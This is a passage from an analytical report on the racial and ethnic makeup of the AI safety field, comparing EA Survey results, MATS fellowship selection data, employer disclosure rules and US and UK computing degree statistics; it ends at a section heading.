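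Men made up 68.8% of respondents to the EA Survey in 2024 but almost 90% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's sample, so using the EA Survey to estimate the share of men among those researchers would give a figure about 20 percentage points too low. No comparable figures are available for race, so the size and direction of the error in a similar estimate for race are unknown.

Rose also found that 44% of respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey had taken their first degree at one of the world's top 15 universities, compared with about 15% in the 2019 EA Survey. If AI safety organisations hire mainly from a few universities, their racial composition will depend on who studies there, especially who studies computing. For this reason, they could well have a larger share of Asian staff than the wider movement, but not a correspondingly larger share of Black or Hispanic staff.

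The survey provides limited evidence on how racial composition differs by career stage. In 2024, 34.5% of respondents of colour said their main approach was building skills for later, compared with 23.5% of white respondents. White respondents were more likely to focus on giving money (29.5%, compared with 17.6% of respondents of colour). If these percentages apply to the 1,866 people who stated their race, people of colour were about 33% of those building skills, 17% of those mainly giving money, and 25% of everyone else, most of whom already worked on a cause. Fellowships recruit from people who are building skills, so their intakes could be more diverse than the movement as a whole even if they selected people without regard to race.

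### Race and support for work on AI risk

If people of colour in the movement cared less about AI risk, that could help to explain a shortage of them in the field. The survey offers some evidence for this, but the effect is small. In *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*, Elsey and Moss compared how respondents in 2022 rated longtermist causes, such as AI risk, biosecurity and nuclear security, with how they rated global poverty and mental health, on a five-point scale. In a model that controlled for age, sex, student status, involvement in EA, year of joining and residence in the United States, white respondents had a slightly stronger preference for the longtermist causes than other respondents.

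The combined score does not separate AI from other longtermist causes. A respondent could favour these causes because of pandemics or nuclear war and rate AI risk no higher than anyone else did. A preference for longtermist causes was most strongly associated with being highly involved in the movement, and less strongly with being white.

The 2024 survey provides a rough check on the 2022 result, although the question had changed. Respondents divided the movement's resources among longtermist causes, causes that help people in the near term, causes that help animals, and others. Highly involved respondents gave 38.9% to longtermist causes, and less involved respondents gave 29.7%. Being white had no substantial relationship with how respondents divided the resources. The difference found in 2022 may have disappeared, or the new question may have been unable to detect it. Either way, the difference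 is too weak to explain a large racial gap in employment.

Career plans also differed little by race. Rethink Priorities found no significant difference in 2020 between the types of career chosen by white respondents and others, and Sleegers and Moss found none in 2022. In 2024 the only significant difference was that white respondents were more likely to plan to earn money to give away (16.1% against 12.1%). People of colour were not significantly less likely to plan a career in research, but "research" here covers every subject from economics to farm animal welfare, so the survey does not show whether the two groups were equally likely to want to work on AI. The survey also reaches only people who already identify with the movement, so it misses anyone who heard the case for working on AI risk, found it unpersuasive or unwelcoming, and stayed away.

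## Records of training programmes and employers

Training programmes and employers can ask all their applicants and staff about race, including people who would never fill in a survey for effective altruists. A programme also knows whom it rejected, so it can check whether it has few participants from a group because few apply or because it accepts few of those who do. Very little of this information is public. The most detailed records come from MATS, a research fellowship based in Berkeley and London that pairs people new to AI safety with experienced mentors.

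### Who published the MATS analysis

MATS (2026) is a set of 31 analyses of applications to the fellowship, dated 10 May 2026 and hosted outside the programme's own site. It lists no author, so the attribution to MATS is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Whoever wrote it had the application data, mentors' ratings of fellows and alumni survey responses, and made recommendations for the next round of selection. MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* credits someone called Sanyu with spotting a fault in the application form. A programme manager of that name runs the application process, according to MATS's staff profile *Sanyu Rajakumar*.

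The tables in the analysis are more reliable than the commentary, which sometimes contradicts them. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* concludes that the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree has grown, but its table shows a fall from 44% to 35% over five cohorts. The commentary also treats a reference from a government or policy organisation as a bad sign, although applicants with one did better than those without. The analysis seems to have been a working document for planning the autumn 2026 intake, and its remarks on race also call for caution.

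### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

MATS's summer 2026 programme, cohort 10.0, was its largest so far. *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, with host teams at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. The following figures come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, which removes duplicate applications.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
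|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors' stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Elsewhere, the analysis gives the number who reached the mentors' stage as about 600. That lower figure may cover only the empirical track, which was by far the largest and was for people who run experiments on AI models.

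Software made most of the early decisions. A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. Language models then graded the remaining applications against written criteria. For the empirical track, MATS combined the grades as follows:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution score was a weighted average of scores for machine-learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics. This stage eliminated about 60% of the people who had passed the first screen. The rest applied to specific mentors, whose teams reviewed and ranked them.

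MATS also multiplied the research grade by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how closely an applicant's experience matched the work they had applied to do. If two applicants each have a research grade of 8 out of 10 and get 7 for everything else, the one with directly relevant experience scores 7.5 and the one with distantly related experience scores 5.9. The multiplier does not depend on race, but it would lower the selection rate of any group whose members had had fewer chances to do research close to AI safety.

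In earlier cohorts, each mentor's team reviewed its own applicants. MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* describes the new process as more centralised and "partially-blinded", without explaining which details MATS hid or from whom. Hiding names can prevent a reviewer from favouring some applicants because of the race their names suggest, but it does not change who applies or what experience they bring. The effect of blinding would also be hard to isolate, because MATS introduced it in the same cohort as central review, having already centralised part of the process in the previous cohort.

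### What MATS recorded on race

MATS began collecting applicants' race and gender with cohort 7.0. It charts the results on race for the six largest groups, leaving out any group with fewer than ten applicants in a cohort. The accompanying text does not give any group's share of applicants or fellows, or its selection rate. MATS warns that most of the estimates are very uncertain because the groups are small, and that many answers on race are missing for cohort 9.0.

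Gender does have a full table. The next table compares the number of people in it with the number of completed applications, which gives an idea of how many people left the demographic questions blank.

| Cohort | Completed applications | Applicants in the gender table | Not in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 878 | 517 | 41% |
| 8.0 | 1,454 | 845 | 42% |
| 9.0 | 1,296 | 700 | 46% |
| 10.0 | 2,210 | 1,373 | 38% |

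The gender table omits groups of fewer than five people, but these can account for only a few of the missing applicants. The number of missing answers on race could be higher or lower than the number on gender. MATS says the race data are a particular problem for cohort 9.0, which also has the largest gap in the gender data.

The people missing from the gender table included some successful applicants. In cohort 10.0, 107 people in the table met the mentors' standard. If meeting that standard means being ranked by at least one team, as 189 applicants were, then MATS has no recorded gender for 82 of its successful applicants, or 43%.

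As in the EA Survey, gaps of this size could considerably distort a small group's share. Selection rates could also be wrong if successful applicants in one group were more willing to answer than those in another.

### Few applicants or a low selection rate

A group's share of a programme's fellows depends on how many of its members apply and on how they fare once they have applied:

share of fellows = share of applicants × (group's selection rate ÷ overall selection rate)

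In the invented example below, two programmes each have 2,000 applicants and 100 places, so the overall selection rate is 5%. Both admit three fellows from the same group.

| | Applicants from the group | Group's selection rate | Fellows from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First programme | 60 (3%) | 5.0% | 3 (3%) |
| Second programme | 120 (6%) | 2.5% | 3 (3%) |

These programmes have different problems, but data on their fellows alone would not show the difference. The first might find more fellows from the group by advertising more widely. In the second, more advertising would mostly produce more rejections, so it would do better to examine its selection criteria.

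In MATS cohort 10.0, for example, women made up 31% of the applicants in the gender table and 28% of those who met the mentors' standard. Across the four cohorts, 7.8% of women and 8.2% of men met it. Unless the missing answers hide a large difference, women are a minority at MATS mainly because fewer of them apply. The gender figures are no evidence of whether the same is true of Black or Hispanic researchers, since different things may discourage or exclude different groups.

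For race, the numbers are probably too small to show whether selection affects a group's chances. If a programme accepts five of 60 applicants from a group, the selection rate is 8.3%, with a 95% Wilson interval from about 3.6% to 18.1%. In MATS cohort 10.0, 7.8% of all applicants in the gender table met the mentors' standard. Half that rate (3.9%) and double it (15.6%) both fall within the interval, so five acceptances would be compatible with a process that halved the group's chances, doubled them or left them unchanged. The interval is even wider for non-binary applicants in MATS cohort 9.0, where two of 11 met the standard, a rate of 18.2% with an interval from 5.1% to 47.7%.

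By a standard calculation, a programme that selects 8% of applicants overall would need about 300 applicants from a group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the group's true selection rate was only 4%. That is 22% of the 1,373 people in the gender table for cohort 10.0. White and Asian applicants may well each reach that number, but Black and Hispanic applicants probably do not.

Combining cohorts would help, since the four gender tables together have 3,435 entries, and 300 is less than 9% of that. However, the selection process changed between cohorts, and some people appear more than once. In cohort 10.0, 567 people had applied before, and 15.2% of them were ranked by a mentor's team, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. MATS attributes most of this gap to returning applicants passing the earlier stages more often. If members of one group were less likely to reapply after a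 rejection, the group's overall selection rate would be lower even if MATS treated every application alike.

Even a clear difference in selection rates between racial or ethnic groups could reflect which tracks people applied to. MATS made offers to 6.4% of applicants to its empirical track and 3.8% of applicants to policy and strategy, with some people applying to both. If one group applied mainly to policy and strategy and another mainly to the empirical track, the first would have a lower overall offer rate even if both had the same offer rates within each track.

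Small differences between groups' average scores also matter more as a programme becomes more selective. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Suppose two groups' application scores have the same bell-shaped spread, but one group's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower, perhaps because its members have had less access to relevant research. A cutoff that admits 33% of the higher-scoring group will admit 23% of the other, or about 70% of the first group's rate. A cutoff that admits 4.3% of the higher-scoring group will admit 2.2% of the other, or about half the rate. A highly selective programme can therefore accept one group at a much lower rate than another even if no reviewer treats applicants differently because of their race.

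### References and other selection criteria

Applicants for the summer 2026 programme could name two referees. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* sorted the referees into types and compared how often applicants with each type were ranked by at least one mentor's team. References from AI safety organisations were the most strongly associated with being ranked. Of the 250 applicants who had one, 19.6% were ranked, compared with 7.2% of those who did not. References from academics in AI or machine learning came next, with 11.3% of applicants who had one being ranked, compared with 7.1% of those who did not.

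References from people at AI safety organisations could help perpetuate the field's present racial composition. Such references are easier to get for people who know someone at one of these organisations. If friendships and professional contacts tend to form within racial groups, newcomers from groups with few members in the field will have fewer such contacts. MATS gives no breakdown of references by race, so this remains a hypothesis.

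The figures suggest a limit to how much references could explain in a single round of selection. If nobody in a group had a reference from an AI safety organisation, and its members otherwise did as well as other applicants without one, 7.2% of them would be ranked, compared with 8.6% of all applicants. The group would do 84% as well as average, which is a real disadvantage but far too small to explain a group being almost absent. The effect could build up over a career, however. A researcher who met the same disadvantage at a training course, a fellowship and a first job would have about 59% of the average chance of getting through all three. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* describes experience of working directly with someone, backed by a trusted reference, as the dominant signal in hiring at technical organisations, so the effect may be larger there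 than at MATS.

References may also reflect ability or commitment that mentors have good reason to value. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* examined cohort 9.0, the only cohort with data on both referees and mentor evaluations. Mentors gave an average rating of 7.65 out of 10 to the 32 fellows with a reference from an AI safety organisation, and 7.31 to the 54 without one. After the analysis controlled for central reviewers' application scores, having such a reference did not improve the prediction of mentor ratings, but this comparison included only 59 fellows and could easily have missed a small effect.

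The case against another selection criterion, the commercial coding test CodeSignal, is stronger. In three cohorts, CodeSignal scores predicted who got into MATS but not how well mentors later rated them, and MATS recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. If scores on such a test differed by race, relying on it would change the racial make-up of the intake without making the fellows any better. However, mentors rated only the people who got in, most of whom had presumably done well on the test, so it may still be useful for ruling out weak applicants even if it doesn't distinguish among strong ones.

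An applicant's first language could also affect selection. MATS ran applications through a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that the program flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%). Applicants with high AI-detection scores did slightly worse. The program can wrongly flag people who write English as a second language and use software to correct it. Any resulting disadvantage would affect Polish applicants as much as Chinese applicants, but not most Black American or British Indian applicants.

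### What other programmes publish

ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches machine-learning skills for AI safety, publishes an unusually detailed report on each intake. The report on the January and February 2026 course gives participants' gender, education, occupations and countries, but not their ethnicity. Women made up six of the 27 participants (22%) in the previous course, ten of 29 (34%) in this one, and seven of 26 (27%) in the course of May and June 2026. These shifts, all in less than a year, came from differences of three or four people, and percentages for ethnic groups would be at least as unstable.

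The autumn 2025 participants came from countries including Britain, the United States, Kenya, the Philippines, South Korea, Argentina and Bulgaria. Home country is a poor proxy for ethnicity, and the list does not give the number of participants from each country.

ARENA's reports are more informative about where applicants come from. The course advertises in "relatively narrow channels", such as the 80,000 Hours job board and the field's own mailing lists, because it wants people who already know something about AI safety. This is a sensible way to find committed participants, but applicants will tend to resemble the people those channels already reach. Applications rose from about 280 for the autumn 2025 course to 571 for the May 2026 course, but this increase does not necessarily mean that the pool became more varied.

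Some programmes state a diversity aim but do not publish figures on their applicants and fellows. The Centre for the Governance of AI's call for applications, *Summer Fellowship 2025*, especially encourages women, gender minorities and people of colour to apply. This may widen the applicant pool, but such figures would be needed to show whether it did.

### What employers disclose

Employers have better information than training programmes because they usually ask new staff about their race. The ideal record would give the self-identified race of an employer's safety staff and the number who declined to answer. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute do not appear to publish such a record.

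On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Under the disclosure rules, a company must describe its workforce, including the number of employees, to the extent that this matters to investors. The rules do not require a breakdown by race, so going public does not by itself oblige Anthropic to publish one.

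OpenAI is privately held, so even those rules do not apply to it. In February 2025 it replaced a web page on its commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion with one about "dynamic teams".

Google published an annual diversity report from 2014 to 2024, with detailed racial figures for its American workforce. The reports did not give separate figures for Google DeepMind or its safety researchers. Most of Google's staff work on search, advertising, cloud computing and other products, and DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Google's American figures are a poor guide to the laboratory's composition.

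The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government's yearly civil service statistics include ethnicity by department and grade, based on what staff choose to declare. The department's totals combine the institute's staff with officials who work on subjects such as broadband and research funding. Many of the institute's researchers came from universities and AI companies, so there is little reason to expect their ethnic makeup to resemble that of the rest of the department.

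Company-wide figures would in any case be a poor guide to the racial and ethnic composition of safety staff. The September 2025 estimate of the field's size included 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic. If 3% of a company's employees were Black, a team of 40 drawn from them at random would have no Black members about 30% of the time. Safety researchers are also far from a random sample, since a large AI company employs salespeople, lawyers and recruiters too. Only a breakdown by team would show the composition of safety staff, and for a team of 40 it could reveal the race of individuals.

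### American workforce reports

Most large American employers compile racial statistics because federal law has long required it. For the 2024 reporting year, private employers with at least 100 employees had to file a form called the EEO-1 with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, listing the number of employees in the United States by sex, race or ethnicity, and type of job. Employers are supposed to ask staff to identify themselves, but may use existing records or an observer's judgement for those who decline. The counts therefore have no category for missing answers, and some may include guesses.

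Unlike many official statistics, the form includes temporary visa holders in its racial categories, which would matter for AI laboratories because they recruit internationally.

The form would still not distinguish safety staff from other employees. One of its ten job categories, "Professionals", covers engineers, scientists, lawyers and accountants, so an interpretability researcher and a tax accountant at the same Anthropic office would be counted together. The form also misses most of the field's nonprofits because they have fewer than 100 employees.

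The commission publishes totals for industries and regions, but the law forbids it to release an individual employer's report. Companies may publish their own, and many large technology firms used to. Federal contractors' reports are treated differently because the Department of Labor holds copies. In July 2025 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case brought by journalists, that the department could not withhold contractors' reports for 2016 to 2020 as confidential commercial information. Those reports are of little use here because Anthropic was founded in 2021 and most of today's safety jobs are newer still.

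California similarly requires private employers with at least 100 employees, including at least one in the state, to report pay by race, ethnicity and sex each year. The requirement covers Anthropic and OpenAI, both headquartered in San Francisco, but the state also keeps individual companies' reports confidential.

Voluntary publication of workforce diversity figures has become less common since January 2025, when President Trump revoked a 1965 order requiring federal contractors to take affirmative action, and told agencies to act against diversity programmes that the administration considered illegal. Google dropped its targets for hiring people from underrepresented groups the following month. By November 2025, Google, Microsoft and Meta had stopped publishing their annual figures, while Apple, Amazon and Nvidia continued. Stopping publication is not evidence that a company has become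 less diverse, but it prevents outsiders from checking.

### British plans for ethnicity pay reporting

British employers with at least 250 employees have had to publish the difference between men's and women's pay since 2017, but reporting on ethnicity has been voluntary. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to make it compulsory for the same employers and consulted on the details from March to June 2025.

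Besides pay data, employers would publish the ethnic make-up of their workforce and the percentage of staff who had not stated their ethnicity under the proposals. These two figures would make the results much easier to interpret than the American ones, because readers could work out how much the missing answers might change them. Staff would report their own ethnicity using the 2021 census categories, and could decline to answer. Public bodies would have further duties, including publishing data by grade and data on recruitment and retention.

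In AI safety, the proposals would mainly affect large employers such as Google DeepMind and the department that runs the AI Security Institute, because most British AI safety organisations are well below the threshold of 250 employees. To protect privacy, the proposals also set a minimum of ten employees for any ethnic group shown separately, and allowed employers to combine smaller groups. A company with six Black and seven mixed-race employees would therefore have to combine each group with another. A safety team of 40 would rarely have ten people in any group except its largest one or two.

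## Comparison with computer science in the United States

Technical AI safety research draws heavily on people trained in computer science, so computing departments and technology employers are the closest comparison. In the United States, Asian people hold a much larger share of computing degrees and jobs than of jobs overall, and Black and Hispanic people hold a smaller share.

### Degrees, faculty and jobs

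The Computing Research Association, which represents university computing departments, surveys them every year. Its *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers the United States and Canada and gives degree figures for the academic year 2024–25. Counts by race appear in the association's *Bachelor's Programs*, *Master's Programs*, *Doctoral Programs* and *Faculty Demographics*. Most of the departments are at research universities, so the bachelor's figures may not match those for all American graduates.

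The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. citizen and permanent resident research doctorate recipients, by major field* also gives racial shares for doctorates in 2024, drawn from the federal Survey of Earned Doctorates. For jobs, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent distribution of employed people by occupation, age, and sex* gives averages for 2025.

In the Taulbee rows below, the racial shares are percentages of US residents whose race the departments recorded. The last column gives temporary visa holders as a percentage of all degrees or posts.

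| Stage | Year | White | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Two or more races | Temporary visa holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science bachelor's degrees (Taulbee) | 2024–25 | 36.2% | 41.9% | 5.2% | 11.8% | 4.5% | 14.0% |
| Computer science master's degrees (Taulbee) | 2024–25 | 40.6% | 43.8% | 4.0% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 59.9% |
| Computer science doctorates (Taulbee) | 2024–25 | 57.9% | 30.9% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 3.4% | 50.4% |
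| Computer and information science doctorates (federal) | 2024 | 55.3% | 22.4% | 5.9% | 6.6% | 4.5% | 57.7% |
| Computing faculty, all ranks (Taulbee) | 2025 | 55.7% | 35.7% | 2.6% | 3.2% | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| Computer and mathematical jobs | 2025 | 62.2% | 25.2% | 9.5% | 8.7% | Not shown | Included in the shares |
| Software developers | 2025 | 51.9% | 39.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% | Not shown | Included in the shares |
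| All employed people | 2025 | 75.7% | 7.5% | 12.7% | 20.0% | Not shown | Included in the shares |

Hispanic workers can also appear under White, Black or Asian in the job figures, so the share of software developers who are non-Hispanic white is between 45.8%, if every Hispanic developer is also counted as white, and 51.9%, if none is.

The broad group "computer and mathematical jobs" includes network and systems administrators, 17.3% of whom are Black, and computer support specialists, 13.1% of whom are Black. These occupations raise the Black share of the whole group well above the 5.4% for software developers. The occupation closest to AI research, computer and information research scientist, has only about 29,000 workers, and the bureau gives no racial shares for it.

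Faculty composition also varies by rank. Among US residents whose departments recorded their race, Asian people hold 50.6% of assistant professorships and 34.3% of full professorships, while White people hold 39.5% and 61.3%, respectively. The data cover more than 2,400 people in the two ranks, including 24 Black assistant professors and 21 Black full professors.

### Two figures for Black doctorates

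Black graduates earned 2.6% of doctorates according to the Taulbee Survey and 5.9% according to the federal data. Part of the difference is due to the federal figure including information science, informatics and similar degrees. For computer science alone, the federal figure is 4.6%, or 30 of 655 people.

Missing data may explain some of the remaining gap. The Taulbee Survey counts 1,909 computer science doctorates, including 140 from Canadian universities. Departments reported neither residency nor race for 410 of the 1,909. If US residents make up the same proportion of those 410 as of the others, about 147 are residents. About 17 of those 147 would have to be Black to raise the Taulbee share to 4.6%. That is possible, but it would be a much higher proportion than among the graduates whose race was reported.

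Small numbers also vary a lot from year to year. According to JBHE's *There Are Large Racial Gaps in Doctoral Awards in Specific Disciplines*, the Black share of computer science doctorates among citizens and permanent residents was 3.4% in 2023. A comparison based on one year or one source could easily be off by a factor of two.

### How the figures treat temporary visa holders

Over half of new computing doctorates in the United States go to temporary visa holders. The Council of Graduate Schools (2024) uses a similar definition in its statistics, where a temporary resident is anyone who is not a citizen, national or permanent resident. A Chinese-born graduate with a green card therefore counts as Asian, while a Chinese-born classmate on a student visa counts only as international.

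The Black share of doctorates shows how much this matters. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate*, American universities awarded 2,595 doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024. Of these, 1,498 went to temporary visa holders and 964 to citizens and permanent residents, including 57 Black graduates. The citizenship of the other 133 is unknown. The same 57 people give two percentages:

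57 ÷ 964 = 5.9% of citizens and permanent residents

57 ÷ 2,595 = 2.2% of all new doctorates

The lower figure is a minimum because it counts no temporary visa holders as Black. If 2% of them (about 30 people) were Black, the Black share of all doctorates would be 3.4%. It would reach 5.9% only if the Black share of visa holders were about the same as that of citizens and permanent residents.

Leaving out visa holders probably understates the Asian share of graduates. Asian graduates received 22.4% of the doctorates that went to citizens and permanent residents. If 80% of visa holders were also Asian, the Asian share of all 2,595 doctorates would be about 54%. The 80% is hypothetical, but many foreign computing students come from China and India, so the true Asian share of each year's graduates is probably far above 22.4%.

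Visa holders are even more common in the specialities closest to AI safety. In 2024 they received 345 (67%) of the 515 doctorates in artificial intelligence or in data mining and machine learning. Among the 155 citizens and permanent residents with those degrees, 90 were white, 37 Asian, 12 Hispanic and six Black. Many machine-learning researchers take a degree called "computer science", so these counts leave out many potential recruits.

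The 5.9% Black share of doctorates excludes people on temporary visas, while a staff headcount includes them. A Nigerian researcher on a temporary visa in Berkeley, for example, would count as Black in the headcount but would be missing from the 5.9%. Dividing the Black share of the headcount by the Black share of doctorates would therefore compare two differently defined groups.

### From bachelor's degree to doctorate

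The Taulbee Survey also covers applications, offers and enrolment, which show roughly where the composition changes. The table again covers only US residents with a recorded race. The rows for applications and offers include computer engineering and information programmes, while the other rows cover only computer science.

| Stage, 2025 survey | White | Asian | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
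| Bachelor's degrees | 36.2% | 41.9% | 5.2% | 11.8% |
| Applications to doctoral programmes | 37.8% | 44.7% | 5.2% | 7.2% |
| Offers | 42.7% | 37.1% | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| New doctoral students | 47.4% | 35.4% | 5.7% | 7.1% |
| All doctoral students | 51.5% | 31.5% | 5.0% | 7.3% |
| Doctorates | 57.9% | 30.9% | 2.6% | 4.8% |

These rows share a source and a set of categories, so their shares can be compared as ratios. The Black share of doctorates is 0.50 times the Black share of bachelor's degrees, and the same ratio is 0.41 for Hispanic, 0.74 for Asian and 1.60 for white graduates. The Black share of faculty posts is 0.99 times the Black share of doctorates, and the Hispanic ratio is 0.66.

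The Hispanic share falls most before students apply for doctorates, while the Black share does not fall at application or admission. Departments made offers on 18.9% of applications from Black students, compared with 18.2% for white, 14.4% for Hispanic and 13.4% for Asian students. However, race is missing for 44% of domestic applications and 31% of offers, so the true rates could be considerably different.

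The Black share falls by about half between enrolment and graduation. Black students may be more likely to leave without a degree, or recent intakes may contain more Black students than those of five or six years ago. If the second is true, the Black share of doctorates should rise by about 2030. The table compares different groups of students in a single year, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Differences between intakes may also explain some of the rise in the white share, since most people who completed doctorates in 2025 had finished their first degrees before 2020.

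Undergraduate figures have a similar pattern. Black students are 8.6% of residents enrolled in computer science bachelor's programmes and 5.2% of those graduating. For Hispanic students, the shares are 16.5% and 11.8%. If students who enrol now graduate at similar rates, the pool of junior recruits for AI safety will soon be noticeably more Black and Hispanic than it was in 2025.

### AI safety beside computer science

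None of the available figures on AI safety matches the American computing figures in both categories and population. The 2020 count of longtermist organisations relied on photographs and included foreign staff and British organisations. Most EA Survey respondents live outside the United States and do not work on AI. MATS does not report any group's share of its applicants or fellows. A representation ratio based on these figures would look more exact than it is, so the table below only lists the shares side by side.

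The computing range runs from the lowest to the highest share in the seven computing rows of the first table.

| Group | Longtermist organisations, 2020 | EA Survey | US computing, 2024 or 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 86% | 75.0% (2024) | 36.2% to 62.2% |
| Asian | About 12% at most | 10.3% (2024) | 22.4% to 43.8% |
| Black | 0.7% | 0.84% (2018) | 2.6% to 9.5% |
| Hispanic | 1.1% | 2.84% (2018) | 3.2% to 11.8% |

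The figure of 12% for Asian staff is what remains of the 14% who were people of colour after subtracting Black and Hispanic people.

The longtermist organisations were much whiter than any stage of American computing. Misclassification of mixed-race staff as white cannot explain the gap, because the largest plausible correction, 5.5 percentage points, would still leave the white share at about 80%. Including foreign students in the computing figures would probably widen the gap. But the count of longtermist staff included philosophers, administrators and board members, and some of the technical groups in it were less white. Nine of the 15 doctoral students in Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship were people of colour (60%, with a Wilson interval of 36% to 80%). That range is compatible with the composition of computer science, though the fellowship aimed for diversity.

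Asian people have the largest shortfall, in percentage points, in the longtermist organisations compared with American computing. The white share of these organisations was 34 points higher than that of software developers, and the Asian share was at least 27 points lower, which accounts for about four-fifths of the difference in white share. The gap may have narrowed considerably since 2020, because much of the field's growth has been in technical research at AI companies, which hire from the same pool as other technology employers. If safety teams resemble their colleagues at those companies, the Asian share of the field could now be two or three times what it was in the count. No published data confirm this or rule it out.

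The result for Black people depends on the comparison. If they had made up the same share of people at the longtermist organisations as of software developers in the United States, there would have been about 25 among the 459 people counted, but there were three. Of the available comparisons, this is the fairest in its treatment of foreign workers, because both the developer figures and the count include them.

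The comparison with doctorates is less clear. The Wilson interval for the count has an upper limit of 1.9%, which is below the Black share of doctorates among citizens and permanent residents in both surveys. When the denominator includes visa holders, the minimum Black share is 2.2% in the federal figures but only 0.9% in the Taulbee Survey (14 of the 1,499 doctorates with recorded residency and race). The Black share at the longtermist organisations may therefore have been close to that of a year's new computer science doctorates, or several times smaller.

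**Hispanic people.** Hispanic people also seem scarcer in AI safety than in computing, but this is the weakest of the four comparisons. The count found only about five Hispanic people, and photographs are a particularly poor guide to who is Hispanic. The years also differ, as the count was made in early 2020, when the pool it drew on had fewer Hispanic graduates than today's. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. citizen and permanent resident research doctorate recipients, by trend broad field*, which uses an older and broader grouping of subjects, shows Hispanic doctorates in computing rising from 38 (4.8%) in 2019 to 76 (6.9%) in 2024.

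The Pew Research Center's *How representation of White adults’ perspectives in AI design is viewed* concerns AI experts' views on how well AI design represents white adults' perspectives. These views don't measure how many AI researchers are white, because a team can design for people of other races. Even a full racial breakdown of the experts in such a survey would describe AI specialists in general, most of whom do not work on safety.

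### Can graduate numbers explain the gap?

A common explanation for the lack of Black and Hispanic people in technical fields is that too few of them have the necessary degrees. On this account, AI safety organisations inherit the composition of the "pipeline" that leads to them. One way to test it is to split the gap between the national workforce and the field into a part that already exists among graduates and a part that appears afterwards:

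part already present among graduates = (*W* − *G*) ÷ (*W* − *F*)

*W* is a group's share of all American workers, *G* is its share of computer science graduates, and *F* is its share of the field. The only available figures for *F* are from the 2020 count, so the results illustrate the method but cannot settle the question for the field today.

| Measure of graduates | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
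| Bachelor's degrees (Taulbee) | 62% | 43% |
| Doctorates (federal) | 56% | 71% |
| Doctorates (Taulbee) | 84% | 80% |

Measured in percentage points, graduate numbers account for between two-fifths and four-fifths of the gap. The pipeline explanation looks weaker when the shares are compared as ratios. The Black share of American workers is about 19 times the Black share in the count. The Black share of doctorates in the federal figures is about half the workforce share, but still nine times the share in the count. The Taulbee figure is four times the share in the count. Most of the fall in percentage points happens before graduation, but the later fall may be steeper in proportion.

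The comparison also rests on a count of only three Black people. If the count had been eight, the remaining factor would be 3.4 instead of nine.

The pipeline explanation accounts much less well for the white and Asian shares. Asian people are 7.5% of American workers and between 22% and 44% of computing graduates, so an organisation that reflected the supply of graduates would have a larger Asian share and a smaller white share than the national workforce. The longtermist organisations were 86% white, a higher share than in the national workforce, and at most 12% Asian, which a shortage of Black and Hispanic computer science graduates cannot explain.

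Computer science is arguably the wrong field for this comparison, because safety researchers also come from mathematics, physics and philosophy, and governance staff come from politics, economics and public policy. The following table uses 2024 federal data to show the racial and ethnic shares of doctorates in these subjects among citizens and permanent residents.

| Subject | White | Asian | Black | Hispanic |
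|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 72.0% | 12.3% | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| Physics | 69.0% | 12.7% | 2.2% | 8.4% |
| Philosophy and religious studies | 74.0% | 5.7% | 3.5% | 8.5% |
| Economics | 63.8% | 16.2% | 4.0% | 7.9% |
| Political science and government | 71.4% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 5.8% |
| Public policy analysis | 56.3% | 9.5% | 20.2% | 6.8% |

This reply has some merit. An organisation that hired mainly mathematicians and philosophers would have a low Asian share and very few Black staff without any further filtering. But even one staffed entirely from the whitest subject in the table would be 74% white, well short of 86%. By the same reasoning, governance teams should have a higher Black share than technical teams drawn from computer science, since Black graduates are more common in political science and public policy. A shortage of Black computer scientists therefore cannot explain why an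 American governance team has no Black members.

The British organisations in the count complicate the comparison because they recruit partly from a country with a larger white majority. The supply of doctorates is also a misleading benchmark for junior jobs. Over a third of applicants to the latest MATS cohort had only a bachelor's degree, and the Black share of computer science graduates at that level is twice the Taulbee figure for doctorates.

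To tell whether a racial group's share falls before people apply to AI safety jobs and training programmes or during selection, researchers would need to compare its share of graduates, applicants and people accepted. Employers and training programmes would have to provide the self-identified race of applicants and of those they accepted, and the number who did not answer. Their records would need to separate technical from governance roles and American from British offices, and include each person's degree, subject and visa status. Researchers would also need the racial composition of graduates with the relevant skills at the universities where these organisations recruit.

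## Comparison with computing in the United Kingdom

Half of the home students who start a computer science degree in the United Kingdom come from minority ethnic groups, as do about a fifth of IT specialists. Both shares are higher than the 18.3% of people in England and Wales who are outside the White group. Minority ethnic people are therefore well represented in British computing as a whole, but some groups are scarce, especially in research.

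### Students, academics and workers

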